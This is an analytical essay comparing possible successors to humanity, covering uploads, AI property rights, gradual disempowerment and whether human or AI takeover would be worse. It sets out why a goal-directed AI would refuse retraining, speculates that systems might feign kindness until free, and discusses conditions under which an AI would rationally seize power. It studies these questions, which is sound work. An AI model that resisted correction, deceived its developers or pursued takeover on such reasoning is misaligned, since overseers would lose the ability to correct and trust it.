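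If Caplan is right, the ems' human owners would decide what happened to the universe, so the owners would be the successors rather than the ems. The ems would be a vast workforce without rights. This future would deserve the same score as a human one, minus a deduction for whatever the ems suffered.

Choosing people to upload for their wisdom would be better than choosing them for obedience, but it also has problems. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggested picking the first few batches of uploads for philosophical competence. A critic answered that this would favour atheists, and that many people would oppose such an unrepresentative group.

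### How competition affects the copies

Hanson's most important prediction is that most ems would earn barely enough to exist. Suppose that the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour and a good lawyer earns $100. Anyone with a willing lawyer to copy can gain $99 an hour by making another. So people keep making copies, the copies compete for work, and wages fall. If w(N) is the hourly wage when there are N copies and h is the cost of the hardware, the copying continues until

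$$w(N)\approx h$$

High wages can last today because it takes about twenty years to raise and educate another lawyer, whereas copying an uploaded lawyer would take moments. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time developers have scanned 1,000 people and discovered 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

Carl Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that small advantages become decisive at that point. If everyone earns $1 an hour and hardware costs the same, a clan that is 5% more productive can offer $1.04 for that hardware, and its rivals can no longer afford to run.

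Employers could save money by paying for less rest. Hanson thinks ems might work 12 hours a day, but an em still uses hardware while it sleeps or relaxes. An employer could instead copy a rested em in the morning, give the copy a job and end the copy when the job is finished. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs". He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three and expects them to do most of the work, often in jobs that feel an hour long to the spur. Whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends, so employers would still need some long-lived ems.

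Hanson's ems are overworked, but they are recognisably people. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom considers what might happen if competition went further. Uploads might hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that did them better. The result could eventually be an immensely productive economy with nobody left to benefit from it. Or minds might stay conscious but lose everything they enjoyed. People play, joke and make art partly because these activities once showed potential mates and allies how capable they were, but an employer who can measure ability directly has no reason to pay for them.

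Scott Alexander has a similar worry. He says that the economy now needs humans only as workers, investors and consumers, and that it could become more efficient by eliminating them from each role in turn (quoted in Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em*).

How much enjoyment would survive depends on what it costs and how long growth lasts. Suppose two clans start with equal resources, and one gives up a share s of its growth rate for things it enjoys. By the time its rival has doubled n times, the happier clan's resources, as a fraction of its rival's, are

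$$2^{-sn}$$

Two hundred doublings would multiply an economy by about 10⁶⁰, which is probably more than the reachable universe could support. If enjoyment slows a clan's growth by 1% over that period, the happier clan ends up with a quarter of what its rival has, and could still do a great deal of good with it. If enjoyment slows growth by 10%, it ends up with about a millionth. When growth stops, clans that own their hardware may be able to keep their pleasures, but clans that rent it will still have to outbid everyone else.

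Hanson doesn't expect Bostrom's future to arrive during the age of em, because people would still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that employers could remove an em's self-awareness and keep its intellect, Hanson replied that there is no known part of the brain they could cut out to do this.

This is reassuring only for a while. Extrapolating from earlier economic eras, Hanson suggests that the age of em might last just a year or two. A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would experience that as one or two thousand years. Physical travel would seem so slow to ems that Hanson expects them to have hardly any interest in space. Space would therefore be almost entirely unsettled when the era ended, and its future would depend on whatever came next. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform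 for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon similarly calls emulation "not a stable resting point".

### Would their lives be worth living?

Hanson claims that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". Their wages would be close to subsistence, but they wouldn't need to suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or unexpected death. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Because almost everyone would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the shame it does in a rich society. Ems who could no longer compete could retire by running very slowly, which costs little. Hanson also thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death.

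He adds that almost all animals in history lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few centuries ago. Caplan replies that this wouldn't comfort a parent whose child was about to live that way.

Caplan also asks why the people who made ems wouldn't use pain to make them work harder. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever do so today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. But Caplan points out that today's employees can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they worked effectively in fear of execution. Hanson argues elsewhere that slavery would bring in little money, because an em's wages would barely cover its hardware. That seems a good reason not to steal ems for their wages. It is a weaker reason not to frighten them if an owner finds that fear makes them produce 5% more, because in such a competitive market 5% could decide who stays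 in business.

The ems' approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because employers would copy people who were willing to keep working under these conditions. Nearly all ems would therefore say they were willing, some because they loved the work and others because they came from unusually dutiful people. We would have to know which reason applied to tell how good their lives were.

Hanson would welcome trillions of extra lives that are worth living, while some of his critics would rather have fewer, better lives. But even for a total utilitarian, a future needs more than lives worth living to rank well. Suppose a given amount of computing could support a wonderful life worth 1, but the market uses it for a working life worth 0.02. A universe filled with such working lives would score 0.02, though every em in it may be glad to exist. Hanson is less dogmatic than his critics sometimes suggest.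 The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18* quote him telling readers who still want to disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### Clans that think alike

Shulman thinks competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members would accept deletion, which ordinary people would resist, so the group could keep restarting from its most productive state. It could also try different kinds of training or brain alteration on a million copies, keep the best result and delete the rest.

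Some people may already hold a view of survival that would help them accept deletion. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who rejects this view of survival could still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

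The same method could keep a group's values fixed. Its leaders would save an em in a state they trusted, test copies of it thoroughly, put other copies to work, and delete the working copies before experience changed their loyalties. They could staff an entire army or police force this way. Shulman says such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny.

In his example of what these groups might risk, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but for a superorganism it would be like any other round of deletion, because it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace the lost members.

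Superorganisms might also prevent the future that Bostrom fears. Teams containing trusted copies from several clans could inspect everyone's territory and enforce limits on reproduction and mind editing. But until such a system existed, clans would face heavy pressure to accept alterations that raised productivity but risked insanity or changed values. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations very carefully, since later clans may descend from them.

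In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that sharing values has serious drawbacks and that groups can cooperate without it. Copies diverge as they adapt to different jobs, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned. A clan that keeps returning to one template loses those improvements, and the template may be worse at each job than a copy that specialised in it. Property, contracts and trade already provide many of the benefits of shared values, and an upload could agree to the terms of its life before its owner copied it. Hanson expects groups with shared values to be somewhat larger than they are today, but not to cover a whole civilisation.

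His point about cost is persuasive for ordinary business, where clans can tolerate some disloyalty. It is less persuasive for police and soldiers, whose employers might accept much less skill to be certain of their loyalty.

Clans that let their members live on would face the opposite problem. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an upload will drift from the original person unless it keeps studying them. One reader could imagine being horrified by his own future self after hundreds of years, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 300 years in less than four months. The author replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed, but the reader suspects this is mostly because they judge the change by their current values.

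Caplan worries about what drifting ems would do to everyone else. He supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Over a hundred generations, roughly one human year on his reckoning, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 0.39$$

This treats every generation as equally dangerous, although a legal system that had already lasted ninety generations would probably be safer than a new one. Caplan himself expects ems to be too docile to rebel. Still, a small yearly risk for humans can become a large one when their successors live a thousand times faster.

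### Alignment as a rough form of uploading

If people can't scan brains well enough, they might train an AI to imitate one. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims this may be the only reliable way to align an AI that is smarter than its user. Its author suspects that any AI that served a person well in enough situations would contain something close to an emulation of that person and base its decisions on it. The claim is about aligning an AI with one individual, because the author doesn't believe there is a single set of "human values" to copy.

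The proposal is to train a network to predict what one person will do, using recordings from that person's brain. At first the recordings are so recent that prediction is easy. Developers then supply older and older ones, so the network has to learn how the person decides. They start with an untrained network because a large existing model might already be much smarter than the person it was imitating. Once the imitation works, they can run it faster and use it on problems such as AI safety.

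The author takes seriously Yudkowsky's objection that an alien actress who could predict everything you would say would have to be smarter than you, and wouldn't share your goals just because she could play you. A network trained to predict someone might likewise become a clever predictor with its own aims. The author hopes that brain recordings will make the task easy enough for the network to simulate the person directly. A commenter doubts this, because machine-learning researchers have struggled for years to make networks behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, and almost every situation would be unfamiliar to an imitation with the resources of a galaxy.

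Other critics worry more about what happens after the method succeeds. One fears that people would secretly abuse emulations on private servers. Another imagines a company that uses faithful copies of people and a rival that designs new minds, which can hold a million items in working memory instead of a person's seven or so. The rival's minds would be less human and probably far more capable. The author hopes that regulation of the rival, among other things, would help the first company, but admits that imitation would be less efficient than current training methods. The author thinks imitation would work best if people paused more dangerous AI research.

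One critic fears that individuals who control whole stars would do terrible things or waste most of what they had. The author worries less about losing perhaps 10–20% of what the universe could offer than about AI killing everybody. A loss that small would give these uploads a score of 0.8 or 0.9, far above the 5–10% that MacAskill expects from futures in which humanity survives. But the author's estimate rests on personal preferences that have diminishing returns to resources. Someone with such preferences could be almost completely satisfied with a few star systems and leave the other galaxies empty, which an impartial judge would score close to 0.

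## How much do institutions and stable preferences count?

Most people live safely among strangers whose values they have never examined. A shopkeeper doesn't need to share her customers' religion or politics, because the law deters them from robbing her and gives them an easy way to buy what they want. A successor's laws and habits might likewise protect others even where its values differ from theirs. Its values might also change after it takes control, as an upload's could over centuries of running at high speed, so its initial values may be a poor guide to what it does over the next billion years.

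This suggests two more criteria for judging a successor. Institutional care is how far a civilisation's laws, norms and organisations protect minds that have no power to compel that protection. Preference stability is how far a mind's values survive as it grows more powerful, copies itself and reflects.

A civilisation can respect the institutions that others rely on without caring about those institutions. Soares expects civilisations that meet in space to have equally advanced technology and no easy way to destroy each other, so both would gain more from trade than from a long war. Even the ant-people he imagines, who would wipe out a weaker species, would keep a treaty with humans while openly wishing to kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. Soares hopes for better from our descendants, and expects them to treat weak aliens kindly even for nothing in return.

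### Shared law or shared values?

Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether future machines share their values. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer law to values*, he describes asking his students what sort of robots they would choose. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but agreed it was very important that the robots have the right values.

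Hanson compares the choice with having to move to another country. You would want your skills to be in demand, goods to be cheap and your neighbours not to rob or kill you. You wouldn't look for a nation of sickly people, or choose one by its answers to the World Values Survey. Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice becomes more like picking somewhere to retire, because people will have little to sell and will mostly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson is optimistic that the robots will do so if they use the same law among themselves as they use with people. He expects the universe to be rich enough for humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place, though not a central one.

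The retirees' comfort has little effect on the ranking, however. Suppose that humans own 1% of the reachable universe and use it at a value of 0.5, while robots use the rest at 0.001, the illustrative score for misaligned AI. The whole future is then worth

$$0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.001\approx 0.006$$

Every human might be happy in this future, but it would still waste more than 99% of what was possible. The score would be much higher if the robots did something wonderful with their 99%, but that depends on their values, which Hanson says we shouldn't care much about.

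Law has the practical advantage that people can check whether someone obeys it. An inspector can find out whether a factory poured waste into a river, but can't easily tell whether its directors care about the fish there. Being able to check matters more as minds become cleverer and harder to predict.

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that fair markets appeared only once people stopped the powerful from cheating. The commenter thought this could happen again if many AI systems kept each other in check, but not if a single system held all the power. A law that protects people would therefore have to include an effective way to prevent anyone from centralising power.

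### Why would a powerful AI obey the law?

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi tries to explain how property rights could protect even people who have no power. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops, the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy.

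An AI that owned property would face the same risk if it robbed humans. Let g be what it would gain, L the value of what it already owns, and q the extra chance of losing all of that once robbery becomes normal. It should leave humans alone if

$$qL>g$$

If an AI owns assets worth 100 and its share of the loot would be worth 2, a rise of 2 percentage points in the chance of losing those assets would cancel the gain. Assadi therefore wants to give AI systems property rights, so that they have something to lose. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett similarly warns that AI systems with no legal way to pursue their goals would have a reason to keep getting better at deceiving people.

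Assadi's argument fails if q is close to zero, and he discusses three ways this could happen. A single AI might become stronger than everyone else combined, so that nobody could rob it. AI systems might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property law. Or they might agree to respect only property owned by AIs. He gives a 5–10% chance of a sudden, software-driven leap in AI abilities that could produce a single dominant system. He also doubts that AI systems will coordinate perfectly, because they may hide information from each other and break promises.

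Assadi's own historical examples suggest that the third possibility is the most worrying. He describes how the United States took land from the Cherokees that treaties had guaranteed them. He thinks this hurt the United States because other tribes then found it harder to trust American offers. But white Americans did not conclude that their own farms were next. If everybody can see who the law protects, those it protects can rob the others without much fear. Assadi hopes that humans and many kinds of AI will work together for long enough to blur the line between them. He grants that this is less likely if AI advances quickly.

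### Children or corporations?

Christiano compares AI systems with both children and corporations, which obey the law for different reasons. Children grow up under laws that adults enforce, and most come to accept those laws as their own. By the time they are strong enough to take over, their parents are old, and the new generation is millions of separate people with roughly equal abilities. A corporation obeys the law mainly because courts can punish it, and it may spend heavily to get the law changed.

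In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, Hanson quotes Christiano's example of an autonomous organisation that developers train to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy, manipulate people or extort money from them. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of its hardware and reward signal.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett quotes Christiano's warning about comparing AI systems with children, but he finds the comparison attractive. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to bring unaligned AI systems into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

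People manage to live alongside corporations, so even the less flattering comparison leaves some hope. But corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. An employee can refuse an order, leak a document to a newspaper or resign, and directors have children who drink the same water as everyone else. An automated company would have none of these restraints. Children are restrained too, because no child grows up to be far more capable than the police. An AI might fit neither comparison if it can become too powerful for the institutions that are supposed to shape it to control.

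### What happens when nobody needs people?

People might lose control of their institutions even if no AI breaks the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that many small changes could erode human influence over society to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a single breakthrough or an openly hostile AI.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described how this might happen in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. Once AI can do all the work and all the fighting, governments will no longer have that reason to treat people well. If 30% or 40% of people have nothing to do except protest, a government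 may also feel that it has to restrict protest to survive.

Life could be very good for a while. Duvenaud imagines families living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Once land or energy becomes scarce, the government might consider it criminally wasteful for a family to live on an acre of land, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving.

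*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that owning the machines would not keep humans in power, and compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100–200 years, in many countries peacefully. Factories and railways grew much faster than the value of farmland. Aristocrats couldn't easily buy a share of all the new businesses, since many started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. Investors also couldn't tell in advance how valuable each business would be, so they couldn't charge enough for their money to capture all the gains.

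A simple calculation shows how quickly ownership could shift. Suppose that humans start with 99.9% of all wealth and it grows by 3% a year, while AI systems own the other 0.1% and it grows by 10%. After 100 years, humans still own about 58%. After 150 years they are 84 times richer than they were at the start, but their share is

$$\frac{0.999\times 1.03^{150}}{0.999\times 1.03^{150}+0.001\times 1.10^{150}}\approx 5\%$$

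People could live comfortably this way, but 95% of the economy would belong to others. Giving AI systems property, as Assadi proposes, might therefore make people safer but also more likely to lose most of the universe.

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another cited the French royal family and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. A third argued that the comparison doesn't hold if humans solve alignment, because aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers who had their own interests, while owners of aligned AI would have managers and workers wholly devoted to enriching them.

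Duvenaud doesn't think alignment is enough, because competition could still push everyone towards a result that nobody wants. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, even if every AI involved does exactly what its owner asks. This seems right, but owners with loyal superhuman advisers might also become much better at agreeing to limit such competition. Duvenaud wants to use AI to improve forecasting, government and coordination before people lose their influence. He admits that he can't conclusively explain why humans couldn't go on collecting a small income forever. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100, but this includes other causes, since he thinks a failure of alignment or a faster takeover will probably interrupt gradual disempowerment.

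*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while states still needed workers and soldiers, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

There is also some evidence that states care for people they don't need. Many countries provide expensive care for people who are too ill or disabled ever to work, although those people often have relatives who work and vote. Hanson claims that people say they care about wild animals, which have no such relatives, but do little for them. One of his commenters replied that Americans have protected wild creatures more with each generation since Theodore Roosevelt. Human institutions therefore do care for the powerless, but inconsistently, since the same countries also have factory farms. AI systems trained on human writing might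 learn either to care for us or to disregard our interests.

Gradual disempowerment matters for the ranking because humans could lose control without their values changing. Duvenaud expects competition to favour "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. Wiblin suggested to him that machines might instead pursue something objectively valuable that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud thought it would be very strange for people to lose everything by accident and still get a future they would have wanted. He would rather keep humans in charge, since they could still decide to create such machines later.

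### Why do minds protect their goals?

A successor that stays in control may still come to want different things. Suppose that an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and its developers offer to make it want staples. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make a million paperclips. If it accepts the change, it expects to make a million staples and ten paperclips. It has to decide using the goal it has now, and by that goal staples are worthless, so it refuses. More generally, a mind that maximises the expected value of a function U will accept a new function U′ only if

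$$E[U\mid \text{switch to }U']>E[U\mid \text{keep }U]$$

An agent deciding whether to change its goal judges both options by its current goal, so the new goal's merits make no difference. This reasoning applies to almost any goal, including good ones, so a kind mind would refuse to become cruel.

The argument has exceptions. An AI might accept a new goal if its developers would otherwise delete it, because ten paperclips are better than none. An AI that wanted to do whatever its developers wished might let them change it freely. The argument also assumes a mind with one definite goal. Current language models trade off their values differently in different contexts, so they may not have a goal definite enough to protect.

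Humans protect their values much less consistently. They have many desires and no fixed rate for trading one against another, so they have no single function to use in the comparison. They can't inspect and edit their own brains, and their values change slowly through age, friends and experience. People also often want to change. A teenager may hope to become less jealous, and Soares hopes that our children will have values that would astonish us. But people also try to preserve their values when they take vows, write constitutions and send their children to religious schools. With aligned AI and the ability to edit their brains, they might protect their values as effectively as any machine.

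### Drift and lock-in

Stable values are desirable only if the values are good. A civilisation whose values keep changing may lose good values it once had (drift), while one that prevents change risks keeping its mistakes forever (lock-in). If a world government in 1700 had been able to fix its citizens' values permanently, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

A small model shows when fixing values is worthwhile. Suppose that a civilisation's values are either good or bad. Every century, good values turn bad with probability a, and bad values turn good with probability b. If p is the chance that they are good in one century, the chance in the next is

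$$p'=p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

Over time this settles at

$$p^*=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

wherever it started. If a is 1% and b is 3%, the civilisation will eventually have good values 75% of the time. One that currently has a 60% chance of having good values should stay open to change. If a is 3% and b is 1%, the long-run figure is only 25%, and the same civilisation would do better to fix its values now. In both cases it gets halfway to the long-run figure in about 1,700 years, which is very short compared with the lifetime of most stars.

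The model counts stability, usually an advantage, against misaligned AI. If an AI has only a 1% chance of having good values, almost any process that kept revising them would be an improvement, but a goal-directed AI would try to prevent this. Stability therefore widens the gap between good and bad successors, because each keeps the values it started with.

A civilisation could try to stay open until it was confident that its values were good and then make them permanent, but a civilisation with bad values might feel equally confident. One reader of the LessWrong post about capital ownership suggested that people could come to include AI systems in their moral circle, and so object less to sharing control with them. Someone replying agreed that people who changed themselves this way would approve of the result by definition, but asked why they shouldn't then modify themselves to be happy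 with anything at all.

### Would people agree after reflection?

The case for staying open depends on b being larger than a, meaning that people who keep thinking correct more mistakes than they introduce. Greenblatt and Bensinger expect human reflection to go well, and Soares seems to agree. He points out that people have come to care about a wider circle of beings as they have gained knowledge and power. He attributes this to people noticing and encouraging virtues they already had, which would give humans with very different customs something in common to build on.

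This is plausible because many moral disagreements depend on factual mistakes or scarcity. Hardly anyone who buys cheap meat wants chickens to suffer, so most buyers would probably accept meat grown without animals if it tasted the same and cost no more. Better advice and greater wealth could resolve many such conflicts without changing what anyone fundamentally wants.

Some disagreements would remain, such as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about what wellbeing is. Others may last because nobody can settle the facts. We can't directly observe whether a digital worker feels anything, so two careful people could disagree about it forever. The result might also depend on how people reflect. Someone who spends a thousand years studying with monks may reach different conclusions from someone who spends them debating economists, and we would need a further value judgment to decide which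 of them had reflected properly.

Even Greenblatt, one of the optimists, expects that most of the value, as he judges it, will be lost if other humans decide, so he isn't counting on full convergence. He still expects to agree with humans more than with AI systems. Shah said this might be true even if evolution didn't build our values into us, because some values may suit many different human cultures but not a culture of AI systems.

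Even agreement wouldn't be enough, because everyone might converge on the same mistake, particularly if they all consulted copies of the same AI adviser. If the good is whatever people would want after ideal reflection, only flawed reflection could produce such a mistake, but if moral facts don't depend on human wishes, even perfect reflection might.

Christiano doesn't think we have to settle this before building aligned AI. He argues that aligned AI lets people keep their options open and continue thinking, whereas they can't undo a handover to an unaligned system. He also warns that no law of nature makes greater intelligence lead to greater goodness. His argument is a strong reason to delay irreversible choices, but the delay is useful only if people spend it reflecting and still control the universe when they finish. Gradual disempowerment could end their control before they decide anything.

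### Comparing the candidates

Respect for other people's institutions matters most while several parties share power. It matters much less once one successor controls everything, because nobody is left to enforce a treaty or a property right. Caring about institutions and having stable preferences still matter then, since they affect how the successor treats the minds it creates and whether it can correct its mistakes.

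In the table, "argued" means someone has supported the judgement with a reason that others can dispute, and "assumed" means the judgement rests mainly on a guess or a definition.

| Successor | Institutional care | Respect for others' institutions | Preference stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans without superintelligence | Mixed (argued): they protect some powerless beings and farm others | Fairly good among equals (argued): people usually keep laws that others can enforce, but have often robbed weaker outsiders | Low (argued): values change with each generation, which allows both correction and drift |
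| Humans with aligned superintelligence | Possibly high (assumed): it depends on people wanting to protect the powerless | Good (assumed): competition could weaken the institutions that people rely on | Theirs to choose (argued): they could keep revising their values or fix them too early |
| Uploads | Like that of the people copied (assumed): selection for work or obedience could change it | Uncertain (argued): saved copies could staff a police force loyal to a constitution or to a tyrant | Very high or very low (argued): owners can restore an old copy, while edited copies may drift |
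| Evolved aliens | Unknown (assumed): nobody knows how often concern for strangers evolves | Good towards equals, poor towards the weak (argued): trade beats war only when the other side can fight | Probably high (assumed): a species with its own aligned AI could fix its values before it spread |
| Misaligned AI | Low (assumed): few goals require care for powerless minds, though training on human writing might supply some | Good only while it has rivals (argued): an AI that could lose its own property has a reason to respect other people's | High if it has a definite goal (argued): it would judge any change by the goal it already has |

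## Would one human ruler be better than an AI ruler?

The human successors in that table are whole civilisations, with laws, rival groups and new generations. Advanced AI could instead let one person take over the world. If AI systems did all the work and fighting, and obeyed only him, he wouldn't need soldiers, taxpayers or voters. A future under such a ruler would be human, but it would lack some of what makes human control look promising. For example, people with better values couldn't trade for distant galaxies if he owned all of them.

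In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a human seizing power would be worse than an AI seizing power for itself. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad, but his arguments leave plenty of room for doubt. One reader of an earlier version that he posted on LessWrong came away thinking that the human would probably be better.

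### Why might an AI be kinder?

Davidson starts with what shaped each kind of mind. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness they could get away with, and often for cruelty. Society punishes some of this behaviour, but nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all day, so people still learn many of the subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers choose an AI's training data and can monitor its actions and, to some extent, its thinking. They also work hard to reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson admits that they may accidentally reward very capable systems for tricking them into thinking a job was done well, but in evolution there was no attempt to reward only good behaviour.

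His second reason is that he found the models of early 2025 humble, cooperative and kind, while people fall far short of their own moral standards. He thinks the models' good behaviour follows directly from their training, so he expects later models to be nicer than people as well.

His third reason is that humans can be sadistic and vengeful. An AI with strange goals might destroy people who were in its way, but it would have no reason to hurt them for its own satisfaction, and developers will try not to give it one. A LessWrong reader added that humans also cause suffering out of envy, religious dogma and the wish to preserve a hierarchy. These motives could affect the ranking a lot, because a universe full of deliberate torment is worse than an empty one.

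Finally, Davidson thinks an AI able to take over would be too competent to make certain enormous mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling a threat from another civilisation or failing to control an invention that lets small groups destroy everything. He calls this "a very big deal", but also says that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well. Anybody who took over the world with AI would have that advice, so the AI's advantage here depends on whether the human ruler would follow it.

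### Who would actually seize power?

These reasons mostly compare an average AI with an average person. Davidson asks about the AI systems and people that would take over the world, and he expects them to be worse than average. The difference may be larger for AI.

We know roughly how much people vary in what they want. Most like happiness, games and friendship, though some also want awful things. We know far less about what future AI systems will want, so even someone who expects them to be good on average should allow for a wider range. A wider range includes more very bad minds, and those that seize power may come from among them.

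Davidson draws this as a graph without figures, but we can work it out with invented numbers. Suppose that goodness follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that only minds below some level t seize power. Their average goodness is then

$$E[X\mid X<t]=\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Setting t at −1 gives these results:

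| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average goodness of all | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share that would seize power | 16% | 25% |
| Average goodness of those that would | −1.5 | −2.8 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are much worse than the humans who do. With the same averages and threshold, the AI systems that seize power are worse once the standard deviation for AI is above about 1.25, so AI goodness doesn't have to vary three times as much as human goodness.

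Davidson then corrects his graph, arguing that whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on how strongly it is committed to cooperating, obeying the law and respecting other people's freedom, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. Two people might both want to end poverty, but only one might be willing to stage a coup to do it. Anyone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to want more power, whether the results they want are good or bad.

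*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* supports this separation. It argues that an AI would rationally try to take over only if it had the right kind of agency, suitable goals and incentives that favoured the attempt overall. Many takeover plans would also require patience, so a cruel AI that cared only about the next hour might never try, while a benevolent one with plans for the next million years might be tempted.

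The correction can change the result. Suppose that the same shares of humans and AI systems seize power, but that they are now the least cooperative minds instead of the ones with the worst goals. Let ρ be the correlation between cooperativeness and the goodness of a mind's goals. If both traits follow a joint normal distribution, the average goodness of those who seize power is about

$$\text{humans: } -1.5\rho \qquad\qquad \text{AI systems: } 1-3.8\rho$$

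If ρ is 1, cooperativeness and good goals always go together, and the averages are the same as in the table. If ρ is 0.2, the humans average −0.3 and the AI systems 0.24, so the AI systems are better. The humans are better only when ρ is above about 0.44.

Davidson has some reason to expect a low correlation for AI. Developers try separately to make a system accept correction and to give it good values. Making it accept correction may be harder, because minds tend to protect their goals. An AI takeover would show that this effort had failed, but Davidson treats it as only moderate evidence that the effort to give the system good values had failed too. Greenblatt, who presented the argument from takeover to Barnett, seems to consider a takeover stronger evidence.

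The correlation may be higher for humans. Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. If ρ is 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AI systems, the averages are about −0.9 and −0.1. Nobody has measured either correlation, and we can't measure it for AI systems that don't exist yet, so we can't use the formula to determine who would be worse. The formula does show that we can't settle the question just by observing that a takeover means something went wrong.

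### What if good behaviour in training shows very little?

A LessWrong reader rejected the starting point of this calculation, arguing that training can't favour a kind AI over one that wants paperclips because a clever enough system would imitate kindness until it was free to act. He already expects the goals of very capable systems to be close to random, so learning that one had taken over would hardly change his opinion of it.

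A commenter, evhub, made a more moderate version of the objection, arguing that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty would affect how bad an AI takeover was or only how likely it was, evhub answered that it would affect both. Evhub guessed that Davidson's view would have been correct if developers had kept to training AI to imitate human text, plus a little training for approval, but expected them to use much more training that rewards only results.

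Another reader thought that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world that barely fails to solve it with one that barely succeeds. An AI that narrowly missed its makers' intentions is more likely than a typical misaligned AI to keep some human values. This gives Davidson's case some support, although a near miss can still lose most of the value of the future.

Davidson also doubts that AI systems would care about anything truly alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and machines pick up. A critic answered that trained networks often learn goals quite unlike the ones their trainers intended. For example, a network trained to find tumours may learn to look for the rulers that appear beside them in photographs. Another reader pointed out that this is evidence about whether AI does what we want, not whether its goals are alien, since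 "find the ruler" is a human idea. The critic accepted this, and said he expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but had no strong evidence for it.

Whether humans could understand the goal may not matter much to the ranking. Filling the universe with measuring sticks would be an easy goal to understand, but the result would still be worth nothing.

### Would a human ruler at least keep people around?

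The same critic thought an AI ruler was far more likely to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. There are exceptions, and a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition mentions Critch's term "successionism" for views that could lead someone to accept human extinction. But most of the disagreement was about people with ordinary selfish motives.

One reader argued that we can't learn from history what such people would do with unlimited power, because no conqueror has had it. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation. The reader thought Hitler could plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone with a machine he preferred. The critic replied that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people. A ruler might want everyone to love him or to cower, but he can't have either if he is alone. The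 first reader expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, and saw no reason why a selfish ruler wouldn't prefer them.

Survival is also a poor measure of how well a ruler would use the resources of space. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that even if people survived a takeover by misaligned AI, the future would probably still be much less good. A human ruler could likewise keep eight billion people alive on Earth and waste the resources beyond it.

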